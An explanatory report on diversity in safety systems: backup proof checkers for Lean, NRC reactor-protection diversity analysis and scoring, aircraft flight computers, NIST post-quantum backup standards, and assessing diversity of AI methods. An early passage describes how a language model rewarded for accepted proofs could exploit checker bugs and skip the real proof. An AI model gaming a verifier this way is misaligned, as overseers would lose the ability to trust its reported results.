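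In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that extra checkers are worth the trouble. He wrote two days before de Moura's account appeared, and knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared relying on one to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that it won't start either. Soon afterwards, an AI system at OpenAI found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. That is good evidence for a second checker, although the bugs were found through a deliberate search and not in mathematicians' ordinary work.

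*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) says that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. A language model rewarded for getting proofs accepted could learn to exploit such bugs instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this without being told to.

Lean's developers responded by shipping four extra checkers with Lean. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction. Bugs could remain in the software used to build and run con-leche, as de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, so Breitner produced another version in the programming language Rust. The checkers are still not fully independent, because they all use Lean's logic, and the proof about con-leche relies on standard set theory and on a check by Lean's original kernel.

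Running a second checker takes little time. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that Nanoda checked the proof in 28 minutes. Writing the proof in a form that Nanoda could check took 17 million lines of code.

A defence ministry could use the same approach where it can state a requirement exactly. A language model could write a drone's flight software along with a proof that the software never orders the drone across a given boundary, and Lean could check the proof. The guarantee would hold only if the drone's position data were accurate, so an enemy who falsified its satellite signal could still send it across the boundary. Lean also cannot check whether a building is a clinic, because that depends on evidence from the world, not logic.

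## How nuclear regulators assess diversity in safety systems

A reactor in trouble may need to shut down within seconds, with no time to repair a faulty safety system. Nuclear regulators therefore have to decide in advance how different a second safety system must be from the first. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked on this question since the 1970s.

A reactor's protection system monitors measurements such as pressure, temperature and the number of neutrons, and drops control rods into the core if a measurement crosses a set limit. It commonly has four identical channels, each with its own sensors and electronics, and any two of them can trigger a shutdown. If a sensor wears out in one channel, the other three still work. But in a digital system, all four channels run the same program. If the program mishandles a certain pattern of readings, an accident that produces that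 pattern can make all four channels fail at once.

Analogue systems had common-cause failures too, but Wyman and Johnson point out in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that such hardware failures are often spread over time. Corrosion might disable one channel in March and another in June, which gives technicians a chance to find the cause. A software fault can stay hidden in every channel for years until something triggers it. The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) lists possible triggers, including an unusual sequence of readings, a maintenance error, a calendar date and memory that fills up after long use. Staggering restarts can keep the channels' memories from filling up at the same time, but it does not help when an accident sends every channel the same readings.

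Replacing old equipment with digital parts can undermine a plant's existing safety case. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) warns that the new parts may invalidate assumptions about independence in the plant's original licence. If they do, the plant needs a new safety evaluation.

### Six kinds of diversity

In 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy with four points. A company applying for approval must assess whether its design is vulnerable to common-cause failure. It must analyse each possible such failure in combination with each accident in the plant's safety report. If a shared fault could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of performing that function, or another function that would deal with the accident. The control room must also have displays and manual controls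 that do not depend on the safety computers.

The following year, Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* explained how to carry out the analysis. The document, usually known as NUREG/CR-6303, distinguishes six kinds of diversity and ranks the ways of achieving each.

| Kind | Most effective form | Least effective form |
|---|---|---|
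| Design | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | Different arrangement of components |
| Equipment | Different makers and fundamentally different designs | Different versions of one design |
| Functional | Different physical mechanisms, such as inserting rods and injecting boron | Different response times |
| Human | Different companies | Different testers or installers |
| Signal | Different quantities sensed by different physical effects, such as pressure and neutrons | The same quantity sensed by a second set of similar sensors |
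| Software | Different algorithms and program structure | Different programming languages |

Programming language ranks last because modern languages have much in common. The 2026 experiment with coding agents supports this ranking, since the same geometry mistake appeared in Pascal, Python and Rust. Preckshot also warns that a different brand of equipment may add no diversity, because two suppliers can buy the same circuit board from one manufacturer and relabel it. Hiring a second company with little nuclear experience adds human diversity but may also introduce basic mistakes that an experienced team would avoid.

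An applicant does not need all six kinds of diversity. Preckshot considers an analogue system clearly diverse from a digital one. Two digital systems can also qualify if they use different computers from different manufacturers and also differ either in their software or in both their functions and their signals. If one developer builds both on similar equipment, the systems probably need different software and either different functions or different signals. Preckshot cites Knight and Leveson's experiment as a reason not to rely on separate programmers alone for software diversity.

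### Assuming that the safety system fails

Analysts assume a failure and trace its consequences. They do not need to identify the bug behind it or estimate its likelihood, which would be impossible for every fault a large program might contain.

The analyst first divides the protection system into blocks. A block, such as a single computer, is the smallest part whose internal failures will not spread to other equipment. Two programs on the same computer normally count as one block, since a fault in one might corrupt the other.

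The analyst then chooses a block and assumes that all identical blocks, in every channel, fail at once and produce the most harmful credible output. If the blocks contain software, the analyst has to allow for outputs unrelated to the inputs. The analyst also assumes that the rest of the system works correctly but responds to the false signals it receives.

The analyst next considers an accident from the safety report. Suppose a large pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water, while the computers that process pressure readings in all four channels keep showing normal pressure. The analyst checks whether another measurement, such as water level, would still trigger a shutdown and start emergency cooling. If it would, and the equipment for that measurement does not depend on the failed computers, the plant may be safe without any additional system. An operator can serve as the backup,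 but only with working displays and enough time to understand the problem, act and correct a likely mistake.

The calculation uses realistic assumptions, whereas the plant's ordinary accident analyses use pessimistic ones. In a design-basis accident, which the plant must be able to withstand, radiation doses must stay within the federal limit, and the containment building and the boundary that holds the cooling water must remain intact. For events that operators expect during the plant's life, such as losing outside power, the dose limit is one-tenth of that.

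The analyst repeats this for every accident and every set of identical blocks. If a combination exceeds the limits, the applicant has to fix the problem or justify leaving it. A fault in one block may matter in only one accident, so a backup for that accident can be enough.

### Scoring two designs

Preckshot's method shows where a plant needs diversity but leaves the amount to judgement. Companies found it hard to apply, and many concluded that using different people was the only kind of diversity they could be confident the regulator would accept. The NRC asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory to find out how much diversity is enough, and the laboratory answered in the 2010 report NUREG/CR-7007.

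The researchers surveyed reactors outside the United States and other industries, and grouped the designs into three strategies:

- Strategy A combines different technologies. Britain's Sizewell B reactor has a main protection system built on microprocessors and an analogue secondary system.
- Strategy B combines different approaches within one technology. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 uses ordinary processors in its main system and chips with configurable circuits in its backup.
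- Strategy C uses different versions of the same approach, such as microprocessors with different internal designs.

The report also provides a scoring method. It splits equipment diversity into two attributes, which makes seven, and divides these into 25 criteria. Within an attribute that has N criteria, the criterion with rank m receives a weight of

c = (N − m + 1) / (1 + 2 + … + N)

With three criteria, for example, the weights are 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167. Each attribute then receives its own weight, A, based on how often 15 existing designs and proposed approaches used its criteria. They used the three signal criteria 39 times out of a possible 45, so the signal attribute has a weight of 0.867. The final score is

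score = (sum over attributes of A × the c's of the criteria met) / 2.71

The divisor is the average total for the 15 cases, so a score of 1 means average diversity. The report proposes a score of 1 as the threshold for approval.

Its worked example concerns a reactor with a digital protection system. The owner finds that a software fault during a large pipe break might take the plant beyond its safety limits. The proposed remedy is another company's analogue backup, which reads the water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure.

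| Attribute | Weight | Digital system alone | Analogue backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1.000 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Equipment manufacturer | 0.250 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Processing equipment | 0.644 | 0 | 0.451 |
| Function | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| People (life cycle) | 0.683 | 0 | 0.478 |
| Signal | 0.867 | 0.722 | 0.434 |
| Logic | 0.733 | 0.293 | 0.733 |
| Total | | 1.515 | 3.463 |
| Score | | 0.56 | 1.28 |

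The digital system already has some diversity because it reads several kinds of measurement and can act in more than one way. But all of it depends on the same computers, so it falls well short of the threshold. The backup passes the threshold comfortably.

### How much the score can show

More than half of the backup's points come from criteria that the scoring tool credits automatically when an applicant chooses a different technology. An analogue system, for instance, gets credit for having different designers and different logic. These differences often exist, and users must cancel the credit when they don't. But the method also assumes that applicants choose the seven attributes largely independently, and here the single decision to use a different technology earns points in five of them.

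The attribute weights measure how popular a form of diversity is, which may differ from how well it works. Because the threshold is the average score, some of the designs used to calculate it must fall below it. The report also gives the divisor as 2.71 in most places but as 2.59 and 2.86 in others. This doesn't affect the worked example, but it matters for strategy C. Using the report's own weights, the basic version of that strategy scores 0.98 with a divisor of 2.71, 1.03 with 2.59 and 0.93 with 2.86. The tool could therefore reject a strategy that the same report recommends.

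The researchers acknowledge that the effect of diversity "cannot be quantitatively determined at present". They tested the score on a backup design typical of existing US plants and on another that the NRC had judged sufficiently diverse. Both passed, scoring 1.07 and 1.24. This shows that the score roughly matches regulators' earlier judgements, but not that those judgements were right. It is most useful as a checklist, since a low score shows an applicant which kinds of diversity are missing.

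### The beta-factor model

Engineers who need a probability of failure often use the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming of the reactor company General Atomic developed in the 1970s. Let p be the probability that one channel fails when the reactor needs it, and let β be the share of that probability due to causes that disable every channel. The rest, (1 − β)p, comes from independent causes. For n channels,

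P(all fail) ≈ [(1 − β)p]ⁿ + βp

The table assumes that each channel fails once in a thousand demands.

| Channels | No shared causes (β = 0) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If a tenth of failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), the second channel cuts the failure rate about tenfold, and the third and fourth reduce it very little further. Adding channels can't bring the rate below βp. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.01 would lower that limit tenfold, so a plant with two channels should usually make them more different before buying a third. For two systems that seldom fail, β has almost the same effect as the correlation r in the earlier formula for joint failures.

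For hardware, analysts estimate β, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, by counting failures of pumps, valves and diesel generators in the operating records of many plants. When there are too few records, engineers can use a checklist to score precautions such as physical separation and different equipment, then convert the total into a value of β. The international standard IEC 61508 includes such a checklist, but it covers only hardware failures.

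The model fits software poorly. If all the channels run identical software and receive the same readings, a bug that stops one will stop them all, so β for that bug is 1. If the programs differ, β depends on the pair. In the 27-program experiment, one pair shared hundreds of failures and others shared none. An average across pairs would therefore be a poor guide to β for the two programs a particular plant has bought.

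Failures are also too rare to give a good estimate of β, the share of failures that affect both systems. Suppose a company has recorded 30 software failures in one of its two systems, and the other system worked every time. At 95 per cent confidence, β could still be nearly 10 per cent. A safety system good enough for a reactor should never produce 30 failures, and engineers would repair each fault they found, so the old record would no longer describe the current program.

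### Complexity, false shutdowns and the case for testing

A second safety system can shut a reactor down when nothing is wrong. If the main system and the backup each do this once in ten years, and either can act alone, the plant will average about one false shutdown every five years. Designers could require both systems to agree, which would almost eliminate false shutdowns, but then the failure of either system would prevent a necessary shutdown. A second system also needs its own maintenance, spare parts and training, which create more chances for mistakes.

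The chemical industry has also had to weigh diversity against reliability. The NRC's 2010 report quotes guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, which warns that diversity "can cause serious problems when reliability is sacrificed to achieve diversity". The Center recommends different equipment only where reliable alternatives exist.

Simpler logic may improve safety more than a second complicated program would. A shutdown circuit with 20 yes-or-no inputs and no memory has about a million possible input combinations, and engineers can test them all. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to test. A circuit that remembers earlier readings is even harder to test, because its response depends on their order.

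Gibson (2022), in *Risk Informed Design*, a presentation for the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that a common-cause failure must begin with some failure or systematic error. Making each system more reliable therefore also makes common-cause failures less likely, which is a good reason to improve the main system first. But engineers cannot know which errors remain in a program too large to test completely. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity as "a protection against uncertainty". On that view, a backup is most valuable when the main system is too complicated to check fully.

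### The change of policy from 2022

The nuclear industry had long wanted more freedom to use arguments based on risk estimates. EPRI's *Guideline for Performing Defense-in-Depth and Diversity Assessments for Digital Upgrades* (2004) already combined such estimates with the traditional analysis. In 2009, after an industry paper proposed using risk estimates to avoid installing diverse backups, the NRC reaffirmed its 1993 policy.

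In August 2022 the agency's staff asked the Commission to allow "risk-informed" approaches, which weigh how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). These approaches could justify having no diverse automatic backup. The Commission agreed, with edits, and *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (NRC, 2023), issued on 25 May 2023, records the decision.

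The NRC said its staff's proposal "augments, rather than replaces" the old policy, so applicants can still use the traditional analysis. On the new path, they can combine measures that prevent common-cause failures with measures that limit their consequences. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* also requires the depth of the assessment to match the system's importance to safety. The NRC's subsequent review guidance, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), gives risk assessment specialists a role in reviewing applications.

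The change can make sense when the accident is rare. Suppose a digital system fails once in a thousand demands and protects against an accident that a reactor would suffer once in 10,000 years. The system would fail during such an accident once in ten million years. If the software were ten times less reliable than its owner believed, the figure would be once in a million years, and a backup might still add little safety for its cost. The case for a backup is much stronger if the system responds to an event that happens every year, because it would then fail to respond once in a thousand years.

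The new path may require a failure rate for software, which is the number engineers are least able to provide. The traditional analysis doesn't need one because it assumes that the software fails. An applicant can reduce this problem by trying a wide range of failure rates and leaving out the backup only if the plant remains safe even at the highest ones.

### Flight computers at Airbus and Boeing

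Airliners need similar protection, but weight and space limit how much equipment they can carry. The Airbus A320, certified in 1988, has two kinds of flight computer from different suppliers, with different processors. Each kind has a control channel, which commands the wings and tail, and a monitor channel, which checks those commands. Separate teams wrote the four programs. Boeing's 777, certified in 1995, has three identical flight computers, each containing three different processors. All nine processors run the same source code, but three different compilers translate it into machine instructions. This protects against a faulty processor or compiler, but a mistake in the source code could affect all nine. Boeing doubted that separate programs would avoid shared errors, so it worked on mathematical checks of its control algorithms instead. Airbus's design protects against more kinds of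 programming mistake, but its control and monitor programs were written from the same requirements, so an error in them could affect both.

### AI components and the existing criteria

Nuclear and aviation regulators have recently begun to publish advice on AI, mostly about how to develop and check an AI component. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It advises developers to match their precautions to the consequences of failure and to how much the AI acts without human control. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn, and favours starting gradually with less critical uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published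 guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and began consulting on formal specifications in November 2025.

Two neural networks might count as diverse under Preckshot's older NRC criteria for two digital systems if rival companies built them on different computers and a reviewer accepted their different architectures as different software. But none of the 25 criteria in the 2010 scoring method covers training data, so two networks trained on the same simulated accidents would score as well as two trained on separate simulations. An accident missing from the shared set could cause both networks to fail.

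The Go experiments are a further reason for caution, because a program with a vision transformer had the same weakness as one with a convolutional network. A reactor owner who wanted to use a neural network could make a stronger case by pairing it with a device that relies on a different measurement, such as an analogue circuit that triggers a shutdown when pressure exceeds a fixed limit. Engineers can test that circuit completely, and it uses no training data that could overlap with the network's.

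## Backup encryption standards built on different mathematics

Most of the world's networks rely on the same few encryption methods, so a backup for those methods has to serve everyone. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is responsible for choosing one, and it has made method diversity part of its policy.

Two computers often need to agree on a secret key over a network that anyone can read. Public-key cryptography lets them do this with a calculation that is easy to perform and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest methods, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. To find the key, an eavesdropper would have to work out the two primes from that product. Related methods produce digital signatures, which show who sent a message or a software update.

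Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because years of attempts to solve them have failed. If someone finds a fast solution, every system that relies on the problem becomes weak at once, no matter who supplied it or how carefully they wrote the software.

A single discovery can also break encryption methods that rely on different mathematical problems. RSA and its main alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on different problems, but a large enough quantum computer could solve both with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. In December 2016 NIST therefore began a public competition for "post-quantum" methods, which should resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

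### Two candidates that failed in 2022

Rainbow, which dates from 2005, was one of NIST's three finalists for digital signatures. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed how to recover the secret key of its smallest version in about 53 hours on a laptop, and NIST did not select the scheme.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, failed more completely. Its security relied on the difficulty of finding isogenies, a kind of map between elliptic curves. For more than a decade, according to *POKEx* (2026), nobody found a better attack on the underlying scheme than a search from both ends, and analysts concluded that even smaller keys would be safe. In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE in the competition as a possible backup. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers then advised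 people to stop using it.

SIKE's users had to publish some extra information about their secret isogeny. In *Improved torsion-point attacks on SIDH variants*, de Quehen, Kutas and colleagues (2020) used such information to break several related schemes, but stressed that they had found no weakness in SIKE itself. Castryck and Decru's later attack on SIKE exploited the same kind of information. *MCSI* (2026) points out that CSIDH, another isogeny method, publishes no such information and survived. Two methods from the same branch of mathematics therefore do not necessarily share a flaw.

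Rainbow and SIKE both failed before NIST had approved either one, so the competition worked as intended. But each had withstood more than ten years of study, and no length of study can guarantee that a method is safe.

### Why NIST chose HQC

NIST's main standard for agreeing on keys is ML-KEM, which it published in August 2024. In outline, the receiver publishes A and t, where

t = A·s + e

Here s is secret and e is a set of small random errors. Without e, an attacker could find s by ordinary algebra. The errors turn this into a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

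NIST wanted a second method in case someone solved that problem. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025) write in *Status Report on the Fourth Round* that the aim was to reduce the risk that a single breakthrough "will leave no viable standard". All four remaining candidates were based on different mathematics from ML-KEM. The table gives sizes in bytes for the smallest version of each. The ciphertext is the message that carries the new key.

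| Method | Mathematical basis | Public key | Ciphertext | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Lattices | 800 | 768 | Standard since 2024 |
| HQC | Error-correcting codes | 2,249 | 4,497 | Chosen as backup in 2025 |
| BIKE | Error-correcting codes | 1,541 | 1,573 | Not chosen |
| Classic McEliece | Error-correcting codes | 261,120 | 96 | Not chosen |
| SIKE | Isogenies | 330 | 346 | Broken in 2022 |

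In March 2025, NIST chose HQC, which uses the mathematics of error-correcting codes, a long-established way of repairing damaged data (NIST, 2025). Dustin Moody, who leads the project, said organisations should keep moving to ML-KEM and treat HQC as a fallback.

BIKE needs less than half as much data as HQC. With either method, the receiver very occasionally fails to recover the key, and an attacker who can cause such failures may learn the receiver's secret. NIST trusted BIKE less because some estimates of its failure rate had turned out to be wrong, while estimates for HQC had stayed stable. Approving both would have added little diversity because they rely on similar mathematical problems. NIST passed over Classic McEliece partly because few organisations wanted it and each extra standard complicates the change to new methods.

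HQC is more like ML-KEM than its name suggests. Its public key has a similar form, t = h·y + x, but in HQC h, x and y are long strings of bits, and the secret strings x and y contain few ones. An attack on one method would not automatically break the other, but cryptographers should try each new attack on both.

### A second method for signatures

NIST applied similar reasoning to digital signatures. Its main standard, ML-DSA, uses lattices, while the alternative, SLH-DSA, uses hash functions. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, and it is very hard to construct another file with the same fingerprint. Most signature methods already rely on hash functions, so SLH-DSA requires few new security assumptions.

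SLH-DSA's main drawback is the size of its signatures. They take up between 7,856 and 49,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for ML-DSA, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) does not approve SLH-DSA for national security systems, though it allows other hash-based methods for signing software. For most other purposes it requires ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so the most sensitive US networks will depend heavily on lattice-based methods.

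### What AI models found in 2026

AI has helped researchers find weaknesses faster. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened the signature method HAWK. NIST was evaluating HAWK at the time, and no working system used it. The model worked for about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

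On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for attacking the kind of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, found no practical threat. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards. But the attack also showed that enlarging these lattices in a certain way would add much less security than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects others to improve the attack, and does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards.

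SIKE's history is a reason to take impractical attacks seriously, but most never become practical. The greater concern is that ML-KEM, ML-DSA and a third planned standard, FN-DSA, all use the same kind of lattice (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). A much better attack on such lattices could therefore weaken both key agreement and signatures.

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum methods, because AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. A joint statement by US agencies said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat", according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). British officials confirmed the discovery and also saw "no immediate threat", according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum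 Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but advised a "measured approach" for most users.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Two days before the joint statement, NIST (2026) had said that Anthropic's published research had not reduced its confidence in those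 standards.

NIST had prepared the new standards against quantum computers, but the method diversity they provided was also useful against an unexpected threat, AI code-breaking. Most web browsers and servers already supported ML-KEM. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), had argued in July that AI had become good at code-breaking at almost the best possible time, because the world was already changing its encryption methods. But outsiders cannot yet judge how much harm the new standards will prevent, because the weaknesses remain secret.

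### A finished standard, adaptable software and time

The outcome could have been worse if the weaknesses had been in ML-KEM. HQC was the planned replacement. However, Bureaucracy Times reports that in October 2026 NIST still listed the HQC standard as under development and had no plans for another backup for key agreement. NIST expected to finish HQC in 2027. Until it does, suppliers have no final version to build into their products, and systems from two companies that used different drafts might be unable to communicate.

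A finished standard helps only if organisations can adopt it. Engineers call the ability to replace one method with another crypto-agility. An organisation first needs a list of every place it uses encryption, including inside products it bought. Its equipment also needs spare memory and processing power. An electricity meter with room for only a 2,420-byte signature could not handle one of 7,856 bytes, and a utility might have to replace a million meters by hand.

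Some devices also need the second method installed before the first one fails. Suppose a meter accepts any software update that carries a valid ML-DSA signature. If attackers learn to forge those signatures, they can send the meter false updates, and the utility cannot safely install a replacement method through the same channel. A meter that could already check a hash-based signature would avoid this problem.

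Time matters even more for secrets, because an enemy can record encrypted messages today and read them after a breakthrough. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the danger as a simple rule. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to change methods, and z the number of years until someone can break the old method. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z

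If a ministry must keep its messages secret for 15 years and needs five years to change encryption methods, the old method has to last 20 years. If an enemy breaks it in 12, the ministry is already sending messages that the enemy will read before the 15 years are up. A sudden mathematical discovery could break the method immediately, and changing methods afterward would not protect messages already recorded. The US government has moved its own deadline for completing the change from 2035 to 2030.

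### More methods and more mistakes

Each extra method adds code that programmers can get wrong. HQC's developers had to change their software several times to prevent timing attacks, in which an attacker learns a secret by measuring how long a calculation takes. Ryan warns that organisations already using lattice methods face more danger from a rushed change than from Anthropic's lattice attack.

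Attackers can also exploit old methods that systems still support. The FREAK attack, disclosed in 2015, could trick many browsers and servers into using weak keys left over from US export rules of the 1990s. Agility therefore includes the ability to remove methods as well as add them.

These are good arguments for a small number of well-tested backups, and NIST's decision to approve one code-based method instead of three is consistent with them. They are weaker arguments for having no backup, because nobody can repair a mathematical problem that turns out to be easy, whereas a supplier can usually fix a programming mistake in its own product. CIRG wants NIST to approve more methods with different designs, even if they are less efficient.

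### Hybrid encryption

A hybrid scheme avoids having to choose between two methods by using both. The two computers agree on one secret, k₁, with the first method and another, k₂, with the second. They then mix the two with a hash function H:

final key = H(k₁, k₂)

An attacker who breaks the first method learns k₁ but still cannot calculate the final key without k₂. A hybrid therefore protects messages recorded before anyone discovers the flaw, which a fallback installed later cannot do. It also protects against a programming mistake that leaks only one of the secrets, but not against a mistake that lets an attacker take over the computer.

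As with any pair of systems, the benefit of a backup encryption standard depends on how strongly its failures are correlated with those of the main standard. Nobody can measure this correlation for mathematical discoveries, so designers have to judge it from how much the mathematical problems behind the two standards have in common.

NIST's guidance on key agreement covers hybrids of a conventional method and a post-quantum one. A hybrid of an elliptic-curve method and ML-KEM is useful if someone finds a flaw in ML-KEM before large quantum computers exist. Once they exist, only ML-KEM will protect the key. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030. A hybrid of ML-KEM and HQC would give longer-lasting protection, but HQC is not ready. The keys and ciphertexts for that hybrid would also take about 8,300 bytes per connection,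 compared with about 1,600 for ML-KEM alone.

A device that uses hybrid signatures must require both to be valid before it accepts an update, because if either were enough, an attacker would only have to forge the easier one. Reactor designers face the same choice when they decide whether either of two safety systems can act alone. Requiring both signatures also means that a fault in either method can block a genuine update. Hybrid encryption has the same drawback, because a connection fails if either half stops working. A power company that used hybrid encryption for commands to its substations would need another way to reach them, such as a telephone line to staff on site.

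## How a planner could assess diversity of AI methods

A telephone line to a substation is a useful fallback only if someone there can still work the switches by hand. Similarly, any second method is useful only if it would work when the first one failed. A planner at a power company or an air base could assess this in five steps: listing the functions that must not fail, identifying the faults and attacks that could stop them, measuring how often the available methods fail together, rehearsing the loss of each supplier and model, and weighing the gain from a second method against its cost.

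### Mapping functions and what they depend on

The list should name functions instead of products. A planner who lists "detect drones near the runway" instead of the name of the current software can more easily see that a neural network, a radar or a sentry could do the job. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has identified 55 national critical functions. A single company can make a much shorter list by asking which failures would injure people or stop the service within a day.

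For each function, the planner records the supplier, model, training data, method, and hardware or platform. The planner can find the supplier and usually the platform in the operator's own contracts. Often only the supplier knows which model a product uses, and some industrial equipment now comes with AI built in. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with security agencies from the United States and six allied countries, is voluntary guidance on the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It advises operators to require suppliers by contract to explain their AI features, list their software components and say where their models run.

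Overlap in training data is the hardest part of the map to fill in, because developers disclose little about their data. Where the planner has no information, they should mark the overlap as "unknown" rather than assume that models from different companies were trained on different data.

Some dependencies are circular. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), an agenda published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that AI is becoming essential to running the power grid but itself needs electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator's plan for restarting after a blackout relies on an AI tool in a distant data centre, the blackout could cut off the tool when the operator needs it. A second model in the same data centre would not help. CISA advises operators to ask whether a product can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier.

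### Naming the faults and attacks

Two systems may respond differently to one event and identically to another, so a planner needs a list of events to judge their diversity. The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive for all its projects that include AI, requires an analysis of the hazards that AI introduces. It recommends that the analysis cover failures in the data used for machine learning.

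Imagine an air base that detects drones with a neural network connected to cameras. It could add a second camera-based neural network from another company, or a rule-based detector that raises an alarm when a radar track falls within set limits of size, height and speed.

| Event | Second camera network | Rule-based radar detector |
|---|---|---|
| A new drone that is missing from both networks' training data | Probably misses it too | Detects it if its size, height and speed fit the rules |
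| A paint pattern designed to fool image classifiers | May miss it too | Unaffected |
| A drone that flies as slowly as a bird | May detect it | Probably misses it |
| A power cut at the computer that runs every detector | Stops | Stops |

Operators can draw such events from their own incident records and public accounts of other organisations' outages. Armed forces also have records of enemy attacks, though they keep most of them secret. The list should include combinations of events, such as a storm during a cyberattack. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI built for statistically describable uncertainty performs poorly in cascading failures and in crises outside its training assumptions.

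Nobody can measure the probability of an attack that no enemy has tried. Planners can instead assume that a component fails and trace the consequences, as nuclear analysts do to avoid a similar problem.

### Counting joint failures on hard cases

Backup systems failed in the same way as the main ones during the North American blackout of 2003. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov call the lack of diversity a key factor in the blackout.

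To find out whether a backup would make the same mistakes as the main system, the planner has to run all the systems on the same cases and count those that every system gets wrong. Suppliers' separate accuracy figures don't show how many errors the systems share.

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes such a test in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. In its example, a company uses five AI agents to detect fraud. A tester gives all five the same transactions, some legitimate and some containing kinds of fraud missing from the training data. If all five confidently approve the same fraudulent payment, they share a blind spot. The tester also checks whether the agents disagree on familiar frauds but all fail on new ones.

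The institute also suggests measuring how similar the agents' answers are and treating strong agreement as a warning. This is less useful by itself, because five excellent detectors would also agree. The tester needs cases with known answers to tell shared success from shared failure. Comparing the meaning of answers may not help much either. Tieman and Markou found that differences in the meaning of models' replies did not predict fewer shared wrong answers after accounting for differences in structure. Their structural measure could help a buyer decide which language models to test together, but the buyer would still need to run the test.

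Banks have plenty of suitable test cases, since they eventually learn which payments were fraudulent, and power companies have years of weather and demand records. Armed forces have far fewer recorded attacks. Even a large collection may contain little evidence about joint failures, because these can occur only in cases that the first system gets wrong. In a test of 1,000 threats, a detector that misses 2 per cent will miss about 20, so the planner must judge the second detector's value as a backup on those 20. If the second detector misses two of them, its true miss rate on such cases could be from about 1 to 32 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

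A planner can get more failures to study by deliberately collecting difficult cases. But the planner then has to weight each kind of case by how often it occurs in service, and nobody knows how often a new form of attack will occur.

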